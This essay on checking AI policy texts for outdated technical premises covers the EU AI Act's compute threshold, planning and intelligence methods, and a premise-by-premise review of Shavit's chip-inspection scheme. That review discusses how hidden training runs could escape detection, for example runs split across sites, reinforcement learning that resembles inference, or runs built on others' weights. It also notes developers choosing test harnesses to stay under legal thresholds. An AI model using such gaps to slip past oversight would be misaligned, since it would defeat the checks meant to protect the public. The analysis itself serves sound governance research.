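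*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, argued that benchmarks do not yet offer enough legal certainty to rely on alone. Models soon reach the top scores, new benchmarks replace the old ones, and there is no standard way to test. It favored keeping compute for now, with capabilities as an alternative.

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's harness and 62.7 per cent with the standard one, so a law with a threshold of 80 per cent would have covered it only if it was tested with OpenAI's harness. A developer that wanted to avoid the law would have a reason to choose the weaker harness. The law would therefore have to specify the software and the inference budget, and officials would have to revise those along with the threshold.

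For known dangers, a capability test is still the most promising of these triggers, provided outsiders run it. Compute can help them decide which models to test first.

### The case against easy revision

Companies plan training runs months ahead and spend large sums on them. If the Commission lowered its threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a developer halfway through a run of 8 × 10^24 would have duties it had not planned for. A revision could apply only to runs that start after a notice period, but if the largest runs grow fourfold a year, they double in size during a six-month notice period. A limit can fall behind the market during such a delay, as had already happened with the 180-day wait before changes to supercomputer controls.

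Every review also gives companies and governments another chance to lobby. France and Germany's request was partly about the costs to their own companies, which are little evidence of where the danger begins. Industry lobbies on both sides. Anthropic supported SB 53, for instance, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The federal bill H.R. 9925 would fix the direction of revision in advance, since officials could raise its financial thresholds but never lower them.

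Critics can also object to how much discretion officials would have. When the Commission designates a model, it may consider the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, benchmark results, the number of business users and other factors. A company below the threshold cannot easily predict how the Commission will weigh them. Wide discretion can also lead to weak rules, as it did in January 2002, when American officials more than doubled the MTOPS limit based on an industry prediction they had not formally studied.

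These are good reasons for notice, published evidence and limits on discretion, but leaving a power to revise unused also creates uncertainty. From July 2025, companies with models near the 10^25 threshold knew that governments wanted a different one, but not whether or when it would come. A scheduled decision with published reasons, even a decision to change nothing, would have been easier to plan around.

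### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) argues that the drafting of the AI Act shows regulation adapting, though critics often say that ChatGPT, released in late 2022, made the Act obsolete before legislators had finished it. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and did not properly deal with a single model that could serve thousands of uses. Uuk's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, pointed this out in August 2021. By late 2022 the Council, which represents national governments, had agreed to some duties for general-purpose systems. Parliament proposed tiered duties for foundation models in June 2023, and the two institutions agreed on the final version that December.

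Uuk is right that the gap was known before ChatGPT and that legislators closed it. But they closed it more than two years after the first warnings, while the Act was still a bill, and a law already in force is harder to revise. When legislators reopened the Act in 2026 for the Digital Omnibus, they did not change the 10^25 threshold.

The late addition also introduced a new technical premise. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, says that relying on training compute as the single measure moved the Act away from its technologically neutral design. The 10^25 threshold reflects how developers built models in 2023, whereas a rule about screening job applicants can stay the same whatever kind of model does the screening.

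Uuk's better evidence is the code of practice for general-purpose models. Legislators left the detailed duties out of the Act and had the Commission's new AI Office arrange for nearly a thousand stakeholders to help draft them. Officials can update the code without amending the Act, but the code is voluntary. Meta declined to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

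## How to check a text for outdated technical premises

Official reviews cover only some laws and hardly any research, so a researcher who wants to rely on a 2023 paper, or a legislative aide who inherits a draft bill, usually has to look for outdated premises themselves. Military planners and intelligence agencies have methods for finding the assumptions behind a plan or forecast, and these need only small changes to work on a policy text.

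### Assumption-Based Planning

The research institute RAND developed Assumption-Based Planning for the US Army, which was trying to plan up to 30 years ahead as the Soviet bloc collapsed. Projecting existing trends no longer gave the Army a believable future to plan for. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) started instead from an existing plan and asked what its writers had assumed about the world.

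The original *Assumption-Based Planning* treats an assumption as important when the organisation would have to change its plans significantly if the assumption proved false. Dewar calls these assumptions load-bearing in his later book of the same title. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false within the period the plan covers. Assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable need the most attention.

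Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions, eight of them unstated, in a draft of the Army's future doctrine. The unstated assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective was load-bearing, because the doctrine made little sense without it. Dewar and colleagues also considered the assumption that the Army would fight alongside other countries' forces. Although the Army had spent a great deal preparing for this, the assumption was not load-bearing, because the Army's plans would stay the same if it fought alone.

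To find unstated assumptions, Dewar and colleagues looked for choices. If an army plans to stress attack over defence, a reader can ask what the world would have to be like for that to be the right choice. Readers can ask the same question about regulation. The European Commission chose a third of the original training compute as a sign that a company has significantly changed a model, which makes sense only if significant changes take a lot of compute. Dewar and colleagues also looked for missing contingency plans. If a plan doesn't cover what to do if a weapon fails, its writers probably assumed that the weapon would work.

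In the later steps, planners choose signposts, which are events that would show that an assumption is failing. They also take shaping actions to keep an assumption true and hedging actions to prepare for its failure. In AI policy, export controls that keep advanced chipmaking concentrated would be a shaping action. The Commission's power to designate a model below its compute threshold is a hedge against the threshold going out of date.

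### The key assumptions check

American intelligence agencies use a similar exercise. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) includes it among twelve techniques for challenging analysts' thinking. An analyst writes down the current conclusion, lists the stated and unstated premises behind it, asks why each one must be true, and keeps only those the conclusion needs. The primer's example is the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington, when many people assumed the sniper was one white man in a white van, but the attackers were two Black men in a blue car.

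The agencies had reason to want such a check. The commission that investigated their mistakes about Iraqi weapons found analysts "too wedded to their assumptions", according to a RAND study of intelligence analysis.

There is little evidence that either method improves judgement. Dewar and colleagues wrote that nothing done in the short term could prove that a planning method works, so they settled for asking whether planners found it useful. Dewar later acknowledged that it is hard to count the surprises a method has prevented, and gave examples instead. In one, a manufacturer's plans in late 2000 assumed continued economic growth. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished. These examples come from a developer of the method, and they show that it can uncover an assumption in time to discuss it, but not always in time to act.

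In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016) describe a pilot review of intelligence reports. Reports that used the techniques considered a broader range of outcomes and implications than other reports, but some still did not make their key assumptions clear. This does not show that the reports were right more often, and analysts who chose to use the techniques may have been more thorough anyway. In a survey of 80 analysts at one US agency, one in three said they never used the techniques.

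Checking a policy text this way therefore has a modest benefit. It produces a written list of premises, dates and sources that other people can correct, which is useful even if the check does not improve the checker's own judgment.

### The procedure

Neither method includes a way to check whether a technical figure is still current, so the procedure below adds steps for dating the evidence and looking up new values.

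1. List the technical claims in the original text, including its footnotes and appendices. Write each as a sentence that could turn out to be false. "Compute matters" is too vague to check, but "post-training takes about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training" is not. Add the unstated claims behind the author's choices, then ask somebody else what is missing.
2. Date each claim by its evidence. Davidson and colleagues published their estimates of compute-equivalent gains in 2023, but many of the estimates come from experiments on GPT-3, a 2020 model.
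3. Suppose that each claim is false, and see whether the conclusion changes. If it does not, set the claim aside.
4. Look up the current value in a primary source, such as a technical report, a dataset or the text of a law. Record who measured it, when, and whether they had an interest in the result.
5. Give each claim a verdict of holds, holds with a new number, failed or unknown. Lack of current evidence makes a claim unknown, not failed.
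6. Rewrite the conclusion so that it depends only on claims that hold. If an unknown claim is load-bearing, make the conclusion conditional on it.

### Checking Shavit's paper

Shavit's 2023 proposal, in which inspectors match saved copies of a model against its training records, is a good text to practise on because it explains the scheme step by step.

Shavit's paper differs from all three premises that a reader might take from summaries of the proposal: that large runs need many specialised chips in a few places for months, that inspectors can tell training from inference, and that only the final training run matters. He wrote that the scheme also works when a developer divides a run among several data centres. He described telling training from other kinds of computing as an unsolved problem, though he considered inference an easier case. He never claimed that only the final run matters,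 although a limit on the operations in each run implies something close to it.

The table gives the result of the check.

| Premise | Date of evidence | Load-bearing? | Evidence by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most capable models need large training runs | 2020 to 2023 | Yes | Models with more training compute still score higher | Holds |
| Large runs need many data-centre chips | 2022 to 2023 | Yes | Up from thousands of chips to 200,000 for Grok 4 | Holds with a new number |
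| The chips are in a few places | Not Shavit's claim | Only for finding hidden sites | Training across distant sites works for small models | Unknown for frontier models |
| Governments can account for nearly all the chips | 2022 to 2023 | Yes | Chipmaking still concentrated, but some chips reach buyers through third countries | Unknown |
| Inspectors can tell training from other work | Unsolved in 2023 | Yes, for covering every chip | Good results on single chips, without reinforcement learning | Unknown |
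| Developers can fix the training data in advance | 2023 | Yes, for one safeguard | Reinforcement learning creates data during training | Failed |
| Every run starts from random weights | 2023 | Yes, for another safeguard | Developers often start from existing models | Failed |
| The final run is what matters | Implied in 2023 | Depends on the rule | Most of OpenAI's 2024 research compute went elsewhere | Holds for limits on single models |

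### The number of inspections

Shavit estimated that an international body would need to inspect about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a training run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end. He assumed a future stock of ten million chips, over five times as many as existed in 2022, each three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, the work would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

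A run of that size would occupy about 1,300 of those chips for a month, or 0.013 per cent of the total. A run that used a tenth of that share would need about ten times as many inspections. The table applies Shavit's formula to other runs, with the same assumptions about the chips.

| Run to catch | FLOP | Inspections a year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading model of late 2026, by Sacks's estimate | 10^27 | 2,300 | 2 or 3 |
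| Shavit's example | 10^25 | 232,000 | 232 |
| The limit on training runs in MIRI's proposed agreement, which Ruiloba Portilla describes | 10^24 | 2.3 million | 2,300 |
| A model as capable as Shavit's example, three years later | 5 × 10^23 | 4.5 million | 4,500 |

The last row uses the central estimate of algorithmic efficiency cited by Pistillo and colleagues, in which the compute needed for a given ability falls about 20-fold in three years. The number of inspectors needed would be about 1,300 at the slow end of their interval and nearly 60,000 at the fast end. A run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP would need only about 16 H100s running for a year at their rated speed, which would fit in two ordinary servers.

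Shavit expected both changes, writing that catching a run of fixed capability would take more and more inspections, while runs near the frontier would probably remain easy to detect. His comparison with the nuclear agency is now too pessimistic for new frontier runs and far too optimistic for abilities developers first reached in 2023. The actual number of chips could change the figures in every row, since twice as many chips would need twice as many inspections.

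Shavit's case for monitoring data-centre chips rested partly on how quickly they exchange data. An H100 could send 900 gigabytes a second to other chips, while a leading gaming chip could send 64. Projects that train models across distant sites exchange less data, but their models are still small.

Physical location matters more when inspectors are searching for undeclared chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that the growing success of training across many small clusters makes these searches harder. Shavit's sampling could still work on a training run split this way, provided the chips are on the official list.

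### Training, inference and reinforcement learning

Shavit had no reliable way to tell training from unrelated work, such as climate modelling, so he proposed exempting some chips from monitoring. Inspectors could then say only that no forbidden run had taken place on the chips they monitored. Two experiments in 2026 suggest that this part of the paper may now be too pessimistic.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200. They told training, inference and other computing apart with 97 per cent accuracy, on models their classifier had not seen. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current during permitted work and then looked for anything that differed from that recording. His method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the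 five-second periods that contained forbidden training, including training he had tried to disguise. If the operator had secretly trained a model while the permitted work was being recorded, the method could miss hidden training without warning.

Both experiments used a single chip, and neither included reinforcement learning. Gargiulo and Kulp recognised training mainly by the moment when the chip updates the model's weights. In reinforcement learning, most of the computation is inference, and a developer could have some chips generate answers while others update the weights. The electrical current in the chips generating answers might look exactly like that in chips serving customers. Despite the 97 per cent result, it is therefore unknown whether inspectors can tell training from inference in a modern data centre.

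A later proposal has the same difficulty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes limiting the connections out of a group of, say, 128 chips, so that the group could send text to users but could not exchange the much larger updates that training requires. Chips that generate answers for reinforcement learning also mostly send out text, so the limit might not keep them out of a training run, though it would slow the delivery of new weights to them. The report also proposes a register of what every chip does, to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. This would help only if the register counted inference done for training as part of the run.

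Reinforcement learning also weakens one of Shavit's safeguards against false records. He suggested that developers commit to their data and settings before training, so that they could not invent a record afterwards to match the saved weights. He acknowledged that this did not obviously work for reinforcement learning, because the model produces its training data during training. That exception was minor in 2023, but if xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 is right, reinforcement learning used about half of that model's training compute.

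### Where a run begins

Shavit suggested that every training run should start from random weights generated by a known method, so that developers couldn't report one long run as several short ones. This suggestion depends on the unstated premise that developers train their models from scratch. But R1 started from DeepSeek's own V3, and s1 started from an open-weight Alibaba model.

DeepSeek could submit V3's training record along with R1's. The s1 researchers had no record of Alibaba's training to submit, so inspectors would need an exemption for published weights. They would also have to decide whether Alibaba's operations count toward the limit. If those operations did not count, a developer could stay under the limit by starting from somebody else's large model.

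How much the premise about the final run matters depends on what the rule is for. If the rule is meant to stop anyone from producing a model above a compute limit, earlier experiments below that limit do not matter much. If it is meant to slow a company's research, counting each run separately would miss most of the work, as Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending suggests.

### The rewritten conclusion

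Shavit set out to give governments high confidence that nobody was using large numbers of specialised chips for a forbidden training run. After the check, a defensible version of this claim would be that a small staff could detect a new frontier model's pre-training through random inspections, provided governments can account for nearly all data-centre chips. Finding no violations would not rule out a model with abilities that were new in 2023. Reinforcement learning and further training of open models would need safeguards that the paper does not provide.

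This narrower conclusion still gives governments a reason to track chips. It also changes which research is most urgent. Shavit asked for better ways to detect false training records, and the check shows that these need to work when a model generates its own data.

### Usual errors

The two experiments on power supplies also show the risk of relying on another paper's description of a study. Both papers cite an earlier study in which Rahman and Tajdari identified training from a chip's built-in sensors. Kimpson gives its result as 98 per cent across nine types of chip. Gargiulo and Kulp give 98.2 per cent as an average across twenty families of strategies for hiding training, which implies a much harder test. A writer who copied either figure without opening the study could easily misstate its findings.

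Authors can also easily update a number without revising the argument that depends on it. For example, one might replace Heim and Koessler's 1 per cent for post-training with 50 per cent, but still advise regulators to count only pre-training because the rest is small. That advice no longer follows from the figure. Repeating the third step with the new value would reveal the mistake.

A single release can be mistaken for a trend, especially the latest one. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI expected growth to resume with the next generation. A checker with only those two models as evidence should have recorded the future direction of training compute as unknown. Models from several developers over a few years would be better evidence, though they may not yet show a change that has just begun.

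Developers are often the only source for a figure, so refusing to use their numbers would leave many premises unchecked. But it is a mistake to repeat a developer's figure as though someone independent had measured it. In the check of Shavit's paper, for example, the share of Grok 4's compute that went to reinforcement learning comes from xAI's own chart. If that share were much smaller, the verdict on fixing data in advance would matter less.

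## How to notice that a premise is failing

A premise that holds today may fail next year, so someone has to keep checking the premises an argument depends on. The best evidence on how often to check comes from medicine, where researchers have measured how long their summaries of evidence stay current.

### How fast medical evidence ages

A systematic review gathers and assesses all the studies on a question, such as whether a drug works. Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007), in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, examined 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005 for signals that they needed updating. A signal could be new information about harm, a main result that gained or lost statistical significance, or an effect that changed in size by at least half.

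The study used survival analysis, which doctors also use to estimate how long patients live after a diagnosis. The method includes reviews that were still sound when the study ended. Leaving those out would make evidence seem to age faster than it does. The median review lasted 5.5 years, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.6 to 7.6. Within two years, 23 per cent had a signal that they needed updating, and 7 per cent had one before they were published.

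Slow publication explains part of this. Within a year of publication, 15 per cent of the reviews had a signal, but only 4 per cent had one within a year of the last search for studies. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* looked at 300 later reviews and found a median of eight months between the last search and publication. The evidence in a policy paper can also be old by the time the paper is published.

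In *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (2001), Shekelle and colleagues checked whether 17 official American guidelines for doctors were still valid. They searched for new evidence and surveyed 170 members of the panels that had written the guidelines, and 71 per cent replied. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the researchers could not reach a conclusion on the last. About half the guidelines were outdated after 5.8 years.

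The two medians are almost the same, but the early failure rates are very different. About 90 per cent of the guidelines were still valid after 3.6 years, while nearly a quarter of the reviews had a signal within two years. The studies defined failure differently, which may account for much of the gap. Early failures matter more than the median in deciding when to look again. Shekelle and colleagues recommended reassessing guidelines every three years. According to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, they based this on the earliest point at which one in ten guidelines could plausibly be outdated.

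Both studies relied on judgement. Shojania and colleagues did not consult specialists in each subject, and *Strategies for monitoring and updating clinical practice guidelines* notes that nobody had validated the method Shekelle and colleagues used.

### Whether AI evidence ages faster

In fields where researchers publish a great deal, the median review may stay current for just under three years, according to *Systematic online living evidence summaries*. Evidence about AI probably ages faster, because a developer may replace a language model before a study of it is published, whereas a drug remains the same molecule after its trial. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that reasoning models had gone from a recent development with uncertain implications that January to ordinary tools.

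That is an impression, and measuring the rate would take a study like the medical ones. Researchers could draw 100 technical claims at random from AI policy papers published between 2020 and 2024 and decide beforehand what counts as failure, such as a figure that is wrong by more than a factor of two. They would date each claim by its evidence, record when contrary evidence first appeared, and keep surviving claims in the sample. The selection should be random because famous failures, such as the 195 MTOPS limit, don't show how many less famous premises lasted.

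How often to check a premise would depend on how quickly such claims fail. If claims fail at a constant rate with a median life of M years, the share that has failed after t years is 1 − 0.5^(t/M). With a median of 5.5 years, 22 per cent would have failed after two years, close to what Shojania and colleagues found. Ten per cent would have failed after about ten months. If the median for AI claims were 18 months, 10 per cent would have failed in under three months and 60 per cent after two years.

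### Living reviews and interim updates

Researchers who maintain a living systematic review keep searching for new studies and revise the review when they find important ones. This is a lot of work in a busy field. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* describes a team that returned after three years to a review of animal models of nerve pain and had 11,000 new publications to screen.

It takes less work to search just enough to find out which reviews need attention. *A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews* describes a programme that assessed 24 reviews and ranked them by how urgently they needed updating. The programme began with a backlog, and the last search for some reviews was already more than five years old.

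The closest equivalent in AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, which over 100 experts help produce and more than 30 countries back. The first edition came out in January 2025. A shorter Key Update followed that October because the field was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication", according to the foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* update (2025). A second update came out on 25 November, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), and a second full edition came out in February 2026.

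In the October update, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl identified a failing premise when they wrote that the year's gains had come largely without bigger training runs. They thought this had important implications for governance. In the February edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) confirmed that post-training was growing in importance but added that more compute for initial training still improved models. Someone who read only the October summary might have disregarded training compute altogether.

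Because the reports make no specific policy recommendations, someone else has to identify the laws that depend on each finding.

### Writing a signpost

A signpost names in advance an observation that would cast doubt on a premise. Shekelle and colleagues suggested something similar for medical guidelines, where later searches could focus on research that a guideline's writers had expected to be pivotal. A usable signpost needs an indicator, a source for it, a value that triggers a review, and a person responsible for looking. Four possible signposts for AI policy follow.

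| Premise | Indicator and source | Value that triggers a review | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training uses little compute | Its share of training compute, from technical reports and Epoch AI estimates | Above 10% in models from two developers | Official who maintains the counting rules |
| Open models trail closed ones by long enough to prepare | Lag on cyber tasks, from AISI and CAISI | Under three months in either institute's tests | Official who plans cyber defence |
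| Only ASML can supply EUV machines | Working chips from another maker's machine, from industry analysts | First chip confirmed by two independent sources | Export control official |
| A threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers the strongest models | Training compute of the ten highest-scoring models, from developers and Epoch AI | Three below the threshold, or five with no usable estimate | Author of California's annual review of its definitions |

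Setting the values takes judgement, but past data can show whether they are reasonable. The figures for DeepSeek's R1-Zero and xAI's Grok 4 would have triggered a review under the first signpost by July 2025, the year after Heim and Koessler gave their figure of 1 per cent.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof leave people unprotected. A trigger value can be fairly low if reaching it leads only to a review, since a false alarm wastes a few days' work. Missing data also leads to a review under the last signpost. Otherwise, companies could prevent one by publishing less.

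A signpost should also have a backup review date, in case nobody thought of the right indicator. A date alone isn't enough, though. Shekelle, Eccles and colleagues (2001), in *When Should Clinical Guidelines Be Updated?*, pointed out that a scheduled review can waste money in a slow-moving field and come too late in a fast-moving one.

### When the indicator stops working

An indicator can stop working before the premise it tracks fails. For example, METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR needs some tasks the model usually completes and some it usually fails. If a model completes nearly all the longest tasks, its time horizon lies beyond the range of the test tasks. METR said in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

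*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new set of tasks that METR released in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that the best models now complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, a set that can measure ten times today's horizon will remain useful for about a year, and one meant to last two years has to measure about a hundred times today's horizon.

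Test scores can approach their maximum even faster. The best result on FrontierMath rose from 19 to 88 per cent in a year, according to a United Nations scientific panel's report summarised in *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI* (Phillips, 2026). A signpost set at 50 per cent would have given one warning, and raising it to 90 after that would have left little room to measure further progress.

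Other tests are unreliable because their questions have leaked or were faulty from the start. In February 2026 OpenAI said SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Of 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59 per cent had tests that rejected correct solutions. CAISI still reported SWE-bench Verified scores for GLM-5.2, which came out four months after OpenAI's statement, but it also used a private test.

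An indicator can also keep working while becoming less informative about the question people care about. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, so they exaggerate what models can do in messy real work. METR's new tasks partly support him. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

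Whoever replaces an indicator should run the old and new versions on the same models for a while, because otherwise a change in the test can be mistaken for a change in AI.

### Evidence from inside companies

Public indicators also miss whatever companies have not published. A researcher can talk to engineers, use the models, or read system cards, in which developers describe a model's tests when they release it. METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research lets readers compare all three with internal data. METR had access from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

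Engineers gave a much higher number. In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity is not the company's. The two figures may be compatible. If AI makes half of a project 12 times faster and the other half, such as waiting for a training run, takes as long as before, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster. It is best to ask engineers about what they see directly, such as how their team divides its compute. Their enthusiasm, confidentiality agreements and shares in the company can all affect their answers.

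Anyone who judged AI progress by using the public models would have underestimated it, because Anthropic finished training three models between July and October that it had not released. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. Direct use is still a good way to catch an outdated claim that models cannot do something, since one success disproves it. A failure is much weaker evidence, because the model might have succeeded with a better scaffold or a larger inference budget.

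System cards came closer but still lagged. Anthropic's September card for Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the one for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR got 1.9 on the same kind of index when it included unreleased models. Developers also choose what to put in these documents. Anthropic's public risk report in August, for instance, put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version gave a central estimate only slightly under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

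Anthropic had set itself a signpost, an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. When an estimate is this close to the threshold, the verdict depends on who makes it and whether they use the central estimate or the upper end. A company should settle both in advance, and preferably leave the verdict to someone outside the company.

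Outside access has a drawback too, since assessors may not be able to publish the evidence they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free use of their models (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). METR's conclusion is better evidence than a staff poll, but other researchers have to take much of it on trust.

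### Scoring old forecasts

A failed forecast is another warning sign, because forecasts and policy arguments often rest on the same beliefs. For example, the failure of Heim and Koessler's forecast of a gradual shift away from pre-training was a good reason to recheck their figure of 1 per cent.

Forecasts with probabilities are the easiest to score. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Someone who gave a 20 per cent chance to an event that happened scores (0.2 − 1)^2, or 0.64, while always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. A long record of scores, unlike a single one, shows whether a forecaster's judgement is worth relying on.

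*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research, is harder to score because it makes many connected predictions. Naam argues that it greatly overestimated how long a research task AI could handle. He writes that OpenAI's internal data showed much slower growth between June and October 2026 than the scenario predicted. Zvi interprets METR's finding as showing progress several months ahead of the scenario. They could both be right, because Naam judges the scenario by the length of real tasks at OpenAI, while Zvi judges it by the rate of improvement at Anthropic. A policy that depends on AI completing long projects alone should be checked against Naam's measure, and one that depends on how soon stronger models arrive should be checked against Zvi's.

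The cautious forecasts of 2026 should also be checked against what happened. According to Zvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one. The top of Greenblatt's range just reaches the bottom of METR's range.
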